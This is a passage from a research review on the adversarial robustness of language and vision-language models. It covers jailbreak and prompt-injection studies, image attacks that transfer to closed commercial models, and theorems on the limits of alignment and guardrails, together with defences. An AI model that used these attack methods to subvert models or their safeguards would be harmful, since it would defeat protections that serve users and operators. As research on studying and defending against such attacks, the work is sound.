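Counting the attacker's choices doesn't explain the pattern either. Choosing ten tokens from Pythia's vocabulary gives the attacker 156 bits of control, and the attacker has to change only one bit, the label. Fort found that an attacker needs to control about 8 bits for each bit changed. At that rate, ten tokens should be more than enough at every model size, yet most attacks on the largest model failed on film reviews. The comparison is rough because Fort measured the rate on one small model and a different task. The gradient account, in which size alone has little effect, fits better,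 though it doesn't explain why the results for reviews and spam differ.

Safety-trained models showed a steadier trend. Howe and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would answer harmful requests and found that the larger ones resisted more reliably. They attribute this to larger models learning more from each safety example.

Their adversarial training experiments support that explanation. Five rounds of training cut the attacks' success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to bring the rate down to a given level, much as the larger networks did on CIFAR-10. They were also more robust when the attacker's tokens appeared in a slightly different place from the one used in training, but no model was reliably robust when those tokens moved to the start of the text.

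Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, an attacker could offset a doubling of the computation used for adversarial training by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. But attacks needed more computation with each increase in model size, and if that trend continued, defenders could eventually gain the advantage. This extrapolation is based on small classifiers and attackers who could only add text.

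### More computation per answer

Reasoning models can spend more computation on a question by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from attacks. In many tests, the model had a clear task, such as an arithmetic problem, and was told to ignore a marked passage where the attacker could write. For a fixed effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read.

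Nobody had trained the models against these attacks, and the input and the parameters stayed the same. An explanation based only on the ratio of input to output dimensions cannot explain this effect, and neither can most of the other theories, which treat a network as a fixed function computed in one pass.

The benefit was smaller in several cases:

- When the rule itself was vague, more reasoning often made no difference. The attacker could find a request whose answer didn't clearly break the rule.
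- Forty human testers needed 11.0 attempts on average to get a forbidden answer at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were nearly equal, at about 16.
- An attacker who could set input vectors freely, with the help of gradients, soon succeeded almost every time.

In the vector attacks, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary ones. When Zaremba and colleagues limited them to ordinary length, longer reasoning helped the model resist the attacks on nearly all tasks, but attacks that used enough vectors still worked well. Even a single vector of ordinary length ended up far from the vector of any real token. This fits the account of directions without data, since the model was never trained on such inputs.

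In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also makes open models more robust, including DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi. But when others can read the intermediate steps, robustness fell consistently as reasoning grew longer. A longer chain presumably gives more places where something harmful can appear, even if the final answer is safe. Whether extra computation helps therefore depends on what counts as a successful attack.

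### Why reasoning helps less with pictures

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a vision-capable version of o1 on 200 photographs from Attack-Bard, which were altered by up to 16/255 to mislead Google's Bard. More reasoning raised accuracy on these photographs, but also on the unaltered versions. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% and then levelled off.

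Their explanation is that reasoning can protect a model only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input. A model can read a planted sentence and, if it thinks for longer, recognise it as something to ignore, but an altered photograph reaches the language model as vectors that already describe the wrong object. They predict that reasoning will help more when the attacked data look more like the training data, as happens after adversarial training.

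They tested this on five models with different amounts of adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA has an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder, and Delta2-LLaVA was adversarially trained at web scale and again while learning to follow instructions. The other three had no adversarial training.

| Model | Unaltered, direct answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
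|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |

The first three models chose among 30 labels and the last two among 1,000, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. On attacked images, McDonald and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit from reasoning only in the two adversarially trained models. Models with ordinary encoders showed no significant benefit, even with 72 or 90 billion parameters.

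The difference between the two models is smaller than "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for ordinary LLaVA and 9.5 points for FARE-LLaVA, a difference of six photographs. The Delta2 results may also have a simpler explanation. Without reasoning, the model's accuracy was 62.0% on both attacked and unattacked images, so the attack had no net effect. Reasoning added 11 points on attacked images, about as much as on ordinary photographs. It could have made the model better at recognising objects in general, while the encoder had already countered the attack.

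On that reading, the weakness is still in the encoder, and a test with InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, also points to the encoder. Reasoning for thousands of tokens significantly improved the model's accuracy on attacked images only after its encoder had been adversarially fine-tuned. When shown one photograph of a weevil, the fine-tuned version referred 28 times to the insect's snout, which identifies the species. The original version mentioned the snout four times, concluded there wasn't one, and answered wrongly.

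McDonald and colleagues also let the attacker use the model's own gradients. They scaled up computation in a cruder way, by repeating a reminder of what the picture shows up to five times in the prompt. With a very large perturbation limit of 64/255, the average number of steps for a successful attack rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA. At 16/255, the average for FARE-LLaVA rose from 18.8 to 27.2. Steps measure the attacker's effort, though, and an attacker who takes more steps may still succeed within the same limit.

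### Robust encoders in multimodal models

If the encoder is the weak point, replacing it should protect the whole model. Several papers from 2026 test this on LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. CLIP is a plausible weak point because its perceptual manifolds extend in nearly every direction of the input space.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compares two ways of making the replacement. The usual way is to fine-tune CLIP's encoder on attacked images while keeping its output close to the original, so that it still fits the existing language model. The other is to take an encoder trained at large scale on attacked web images and captions, and train the language model to work with it. Under strong attacks, models built the second way answered questions about images 11.7% more accurately on average and scored 28 points higher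 on CIDEr, which measures how well a caption matches captions written by people.

The gain came from the training data as well as size. Encoders trained on adversarial images with captions transferred their robustness to new tasks much better than those adversarially trained only on ImageNet labels. This agrees with the image-only results, in which more varied data improved robustness more than extra parameters did.

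Adversarial training of a complete LLaVA model helped only when the encoder had been made robust first. It added 4.3% to accuracy on questions under attack with a robust encoder, but made a model with an ordinary encoder worse on both clean and attacked images. The language model apparently can't learn to correct an encoder whose output an attacker can change almost arbitrarily.

A further test supports this. Randomly altering a picture just before an ordinary model read it raised the model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacks had used gradients from the whole model, but altering only the picture undid most of their effect. The attacker did not know about the alterations, and one who did could allow for them, so the result is better evidence of where the attack acts than of how safe such a model would be.

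Researchers are also still improving the fine-tuning of CLIP itself. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, found that training CLIP to match attacked pictures to class names makes it more robust on those classes, while training it to keep the encoder's output stable makes it more robust on new ones. Their combined model outperformed both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, also trained for stable output, but matched pictures to full captions instead of class names. They report better results than earlier methods on classification, captioning and question answering under attacks of size 2/255.

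The attacks a model learns to resist thus depend on what it learns to recognise, as the non-robust features account would suggest. An account based on input dimension alone predicts no difference between these encoders, since they all take the same kind of image as input.

### Pictures that fool several models

An attacker who can't see inside a model can prepare a picture on an open model and try it on the closed one. The Attack-Bard images, made for other models, misled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. In the newest study, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used open models to prepare pictures that looked nearly unchanged but made closed commercial models describe something the attacker had chosen. Their method outperformed earlier ones on both open and closed models. They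 say systems such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash may have inherited this weakness from their image encoders.

Several years of growth in size, data and reasoning have therefore not removed the problem. It is less clear whether newer models are harder to fool, because the attacks have also improved.

Transfer between separately trained models is hard to explain by quirks of a single network. Leftover starting weights differ at random between models, and the adversarial examples that Nakkiran built from one network's quirks hardly ever fooled another. Transfer is easier to explain if different models learn the same fragile patterns from similar data or arrange their features in similar ways. Alternatively, the altered pictures may contain faint but real traces of the chosen content, like the traces of blue sky in Goh's explanation of the relabelling experiment.

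Transfer also depends heavily on which two models are involved. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested four models that match pictures with captions, using each in turn to prepare attacks on the other three. Success rates varied substantially between pairs, and a high rate in one direction did not imply a high rate in the other. Similarity between two models can't fully explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. One model may be more robust, or may rely on only some of the patterns the other uses. A closed model that withstands attack pictures prepared on one open model may still fail on those prepared on another.

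### Sound

Sound resembles pictures more than text because it consists of many values that can each change by a tiny amount. Ten seconds of speech recorded at 16,000 samples per second contain 160,000 values, slightly more than a 224-pixel-square colour photograph. The gradient account predicts that longer recordings and higher sampling rates will make an ordinarily trained model easier to fool, just as higher image resolution does.

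Howe and colleagues cite three papers from 2017 and 2018 that found adversarial examples in speech recognition systems. Those systems only turned speech into text, so the results don't show how vulnerable a general model that accepts audio would be. If the pattern found for images holds for sound, vulnerability to audio attacks will depend mostly on the part of the model that turns sound into vectors, and using a larger language model will help little.

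### What closed models keep outsiders from testing

Most of the theories make predictions about quantities that only a model's owner can measure. Without gradients, an outsider can't search for the smallest change that fools a model and has to rely on transfer, which means building an attack on an open model and trying it on the closed one. A successful attack proves that the closed model is vulnerable to changes of that size. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the open model may have been a poor stand-in or a separate filter may have blocked the image.

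Outsiders also can't check how many output tokens each of a closed model's input dimensions controls, how many features the model stores per dimension, or how far its perceptual manifolds extend. They often don't know its parameter count or how it resizes pictures, so they can't tell which kind of growth changed its robustness. Zaremba and colleagues could attack o1's input vectors because they worked at OpenAI, whereas customers can send only text and pictures.

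A developer could test the effect of size without releasing a model. It would take models of several sizes from one family, all with the same image encoder trained in the same way, attack them with full access to their gradients, and publish the smallest image change that succeeds against each. If that change hardly grew with the size of the language model, the result would support the evidence from open models that the encoder limits robustness.

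## What it would mean for vulnerability to be irreducible

Full access to every model in use would show how vulnerable those models are, but not whether a better one could escape. When researchers call adversarial examples unavoidable, they may mean any of four things:

- Existence: some input has an adversarial example.
- Prevalence: most inputs have one.
- Feasible attack: an attacker can find one with a realistic amount of computation.
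- Infeasible learning: no training method can find a robust model with a realistic amount of computation, even if such a model exists.

The existence of adversarial examples is nearly trivial, because a model that uses two labels has a boundary between them and some input lies right beside it. Vulnerability would be irreducible in the strict sense if adversarial examples were common for every possible model, even with perturbations too small to change the true label. The practical effect would be much the same if robust models existed but learning one were infeasible.

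### Why no claim implies the next

Adversarial examples can exist but be rare. Suppose each input is a single number that averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. An attacker who can change the number by 0.5 can fool the classifier only on inputs at least five standard deviations from their class average, which make up about three in ten million.

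Adversarial examples can also be common but practically impossible to find. An otherwise accurate image classifier could give a wrong label whenever the lowest bits of 128 particular colour values match a secret password. Setting those bits changes each value by at most one grey level, so every picture has an adversarial example that looks the same to a person. If the classifier stores the password only in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse, an attacker who can read every parameter still needs about 10³⁸ guesses.

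*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proves more generally that any task with an accurate classifier that is vulnerable to changes in a few input values can be turned into a related task on which attackers with limited computation rarely succeed. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) rules out this protection for inputs made of independent parts, unless the model's error rate is negligible. The 2018 theorem doesn't apply to the classifier with the password because that classifier almost never errs on unaltered pictures. Ordinary image classifiers don't have this computational protection.

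Finally, attacks can be easy even when a robust model is easy to learn. Gilmer and colleagues attacked networks trained to tell two concentric spheres apart and found errors. But Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) point out in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that a simple classifier solves this task robustly by measuring the length of the input.

### Human vision as an existence proof

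People seem to be robust classifiers, and both Bubeck and colleagues and Pal and colleagues take this as evidence against theorems that rule such classifiers out. The argument has five premises:

1. People recognise objects in photographs with few errors.
2. Changes as small as those that fool networks don't change people's answers.
3. No better-chosen change of the same size would do so either.
4. The correct answer doesn't simply mean whatever people say.
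5. A machine could compute what the human visual system computes.

If all five hold, a robust classifier exists, and any theorem that excludes it must assume something false about photographs.

The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note that if a mistake meant any departure from human judgement, nobody could fool a person. They therefore treated the label people give with unlimited time as correct, and tested people who saw the picture only briefly. Under this definition, people with unlimited time still cannot be mistaken.

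### Small changes that shift human judgement

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They used ten networks to perturb the pictures, at an L∞ budget of 32/255. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but broke its match with the picture. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. When the picture showed neither class, people chose the attacker's target more than half the time.

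*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data, with an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the upright perturbations. In a separate test with cats and dogs and no time limit, people still made more errors (13.5% against 8.9%), though the researchers accept that such large perturbations may simply have covered up useful parts of the picture.

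They then ran three experiments with smaller changes, no time limit and nearly 400 people each. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and chose which looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the researchers had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", for example, though the photograph showed neither. At a budget of 2/255, people's choices followed the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time. When people had to name what a picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, so the perturbations influenced a forced choice without changing what people saw.

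Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects. They used adversarially trained ResNet-50s to alter 224-by-224-pixel photographs within an L2 budget of 30. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect.

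| Experiment | Typical or largest change per value | Effect on people | Effect on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief viewing | 32/255 | Error rate 4 to 9 points higher | 57% to 89% of attacks fooled networks not used to make them |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, unlimited viewing | 2/255 | 52% of choices followed the attack | 85.3% of choices followed the attack |
| Gaziv and colleagues, brief viewing | about 20/255 | About 90% of answers changed | Robust networks needed about half the L2 budget for the same effect |

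A budget of 4/255 reduces an ordinary ImageNet network to 0% robust accuracy. On a picture of this size, a perturbation within that budget has an L2 norm of at most 6.1, about a fifth of what Gaziv and colleagues used. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people easily detect perturbations of 8/255 but detect smaller ones poorly. The second premise therefore holds fairly well at the budgets that defeat ordinary networks, apart from a slight bias.

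The large changes are also not clearly mistakes. If most people see a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, the true label has arguably changed. On that view, the experiment shows how much robustness it makes sense to ask for. At an L2 budget of 30, a classifier that still labeled the image "dog" would give a different label from most people.

The third premise is much less secure, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. Experimenters have to attack a network that resembles it and hope that the attack transfers. Attacks on ordinary networks produced almost no changes that affected people at a budget of 30, while attacks on adversarially trained networks produced changes that worked 90% of the time. A better model of human vision might yield smaller changes that work, so Gaziv and colleagues call their figures lower bounds on human sensitivity.

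Recordings from a monkey's brain support this caution. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked 21 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Each day they refitted a network to the recorded responses and used it to design the next day's attacks. From the second day to the sixth, the effect of image changes with an L2 norm of 1 grew 2.7-fold. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. A monkey's decisions draw on many neurons, so sensitive neurons don't prove that the monkey would misjudge the picture.

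Human robustness also differs from the kind that adversarial training produces, since making networks robust to small changes evidently doesn't make them see images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, each made so that two of four robust ImageNet networks disagreed on its label, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted better. Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to divide it from another network, but the average had to be about 50% because every answer matched exactly one of the two networks. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

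### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even if human vision proves that a robust classifier exists, a training method may be unable to find one. Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right method. They argue that data is probably not the obstacle and prove that computation can be one.

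Their argument about data works by elimination. Suppose the learner has a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. A candidate that often fails under attack will soon fail on the training examples too, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In the task of Schmidt and colleagues, with 3,072 input values, the candidates are the 2³⁰⁷² possible patterns of signs. The natural logarithm of that number is about 2,100, so a number of examples proportional to 2,100 is enough. Testing every candidate, however, would take about 10⁹²⁵ trials. Averaging the examples avoids this search in their task, but there may be no similar shortcut in others.

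Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. They started with normally distributed noise in many dimensions and picked a few directions at random. Along those directions, they placed the two classes far apart, but in a pattern whose averages, variances and many higher moments match those of the noise. A classifier that uses these directions can withstand large changes to its input, but the directions are hard to find because the data along them looks like noise. The classes also differ in a way that a simple linear classifier can easily learn, but a small change to the input can reverse that difference.

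The proof covers learners in the statistical query model, which can only query averages over the data, such as the average gradient of a loss. Most common training methods work this way, including gradient descent. For this task, they need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension, even if every answer is extremely precise. The proof doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, though Bubeck and colleagues expect those to need exponentially many examples.

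A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), removed the restriction to statistical queries. It constructed a task whose best classifier withstands changes about as large as the inputs. If a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient method can learn to do this task robustly.

It is an open question whether recognising photographs is hard in this sense. The progress of adversarial training suggests that much of it isn't. Adversarial training relies on gradient descent, so it should do little better than guessing on the 2018 task. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy was below 50% when Bubeck and colleagues wrote, and it has since reached 73.7%. The remaining errors could still come from patterns that are hard to learn. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that matching people on CIFAR-10 would take 10³⁰ operations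 also shows that an amount of computation can be infeasible without being exponential.

Structure in the data can make robust classifiers easier to find. Pal and colleagues have no general method for finding the ones they prove exist, but for data that lie near several low-dimensional flat subspaces, they construct a classifier with proven robustness guarantees. On MNIST, it provably withstood some changes for which randomized smoothing, a standard method, gave no guarantee.

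### Impossibility arguments for language models

The arguments about language models concern forbidden outputs rather than small changes to the input. They rely on the length of texts or the limits of computation, and hardly at all on the dimension of the input.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, where the ill-behaved part has a small weight α. Text in a prompt can act as evidence that shifts the balance between them, much as a few sentences can reveal which of two people wrote a letter. They prove that if α is above zero and the two parts remain distinguishable, some prompt makes the model behave almost entirely like the ill-behaved part. The prompt's length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With their estimates for Llama models, making the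 ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer adds less than one and a half sentences to the prompt.

The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the bad behaviour completely. It also assumes that the bad part keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt, and a safety-trained model might contain no such part. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the parts of a real model, so they used a separately fine-tuned model as a stand-in for their measurements. The bound doesn't include the number of parameters or the dimension of the vectors.

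In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic, to prove that for any checker there is a true statement about some forbidden prompt that the checker can't verify. But that statement is that no short program can produce the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without verifying this. For example, a filter that blocks everything lets no forbidden prompt through.

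Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) allow for that case in *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* by requiring a perfect filter to block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, such a filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever perform a harmful action, so no filter can perfectly enforce a ban on such programs from their text alone.

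This limit is narrower than it sounds:

- If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a perfect filter exists in principle, though building or running it may be impractical.
- The theorem sets no minimum for the average error, which could be tiny in ordinary use.
- A monitor that sees every action of a running program and can stop each one can enforce a ban on specified actions perfectly.
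- A particular program may still have a proof of safety. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains, the absence of a general test doesn't rule out proofs in individual cases, although each proof depends on conditions such as a sound verifier.

Arguments of this kind prove that some failure exists, but not that most ordinary inputs lie close to one. They therefore can't support the claim that small changes to pictures must always fool a multimodal model.

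### Ways out and what they cost

Higham (2023) observes in *Can We Rely on AI?* that a designer can escape an inevitability theorem by breaking one of its assumptions. One option is to let the model refuse inputs near the boundary between labels, so that a small change to an input leads to a refusal instead of an error. For data spread evenly over a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, if a model refuses 1% of inputs, the average input is within 0.042 of a refused one, by the same formula that gives the distance to an error. Refusal works where someone can take over, as when a doctor reads a scan that a program has declined, but a car can't safely stop in traffic every time an attacker triggers a refusal. Amer and colleagues add that a language model's refusal may withhold a warning or a remedy that someone needs.

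Discarding detail leaves the attacker fewer directions to use. Higham suggests measuring the intrinsic dimension of the inputs and layers, and reducing it if necessary. The human eye also discards detail, seeing sharply only near the centre of its gaze. But blurring alone is a weak defence. Elsayed and colleagues put a layer that imitates this blur in front of several networks, and an attack that accounted for the blur still reduced their accuracy to zero at a perturbation size of 32/255. Discarding more detail lowers accuracy on tasks that depend on it, such as telling which image generator made a picture.

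Randomness can guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter a model's answer. In randomized smoothing, the model labels many copies of the input with different random noise and returns the most common label. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a share p of copies would get that label, no change with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Guaranteeing the same change per pixel takes much more noise at higher resolution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guarantee covers an L2 norm of 0.58. Spread evenly, that is 2.7 grey levels per value in a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.4 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. To cover every change of up to 4/255 in such a photograph, σ would have to be 2.6, or 2.6 times the range from black to white, and the noise would hide the picture. The model also has to process every copy. For filters, randomness doesn't remove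 the limit on perfect enforcement. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can decide what is forbidden, every randomised filter has some output on which it is wrong at least half the time.

Developers can also limit what attackers see and do, by hiding gradients, restricting the number of attempts or capping the length of prompts. Wolf and colleagues note that a cap could in theory protect a model, because rarer bad behaviours take longer prompts to trigger, but it would also stop people from submitting long documents. Hiding gradients keeps independent researchers from measuring robustness and doesn't stop attacks that transfer from other models. Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers without access to the gradients of human vision. These limits make attacks rarer but don't remove the flaw. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and one in a million comes from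 an attacker, it faces 100 attacks a day. If one attack in ten succeeds, the service fails ten times a day, however accurate it is for other users.
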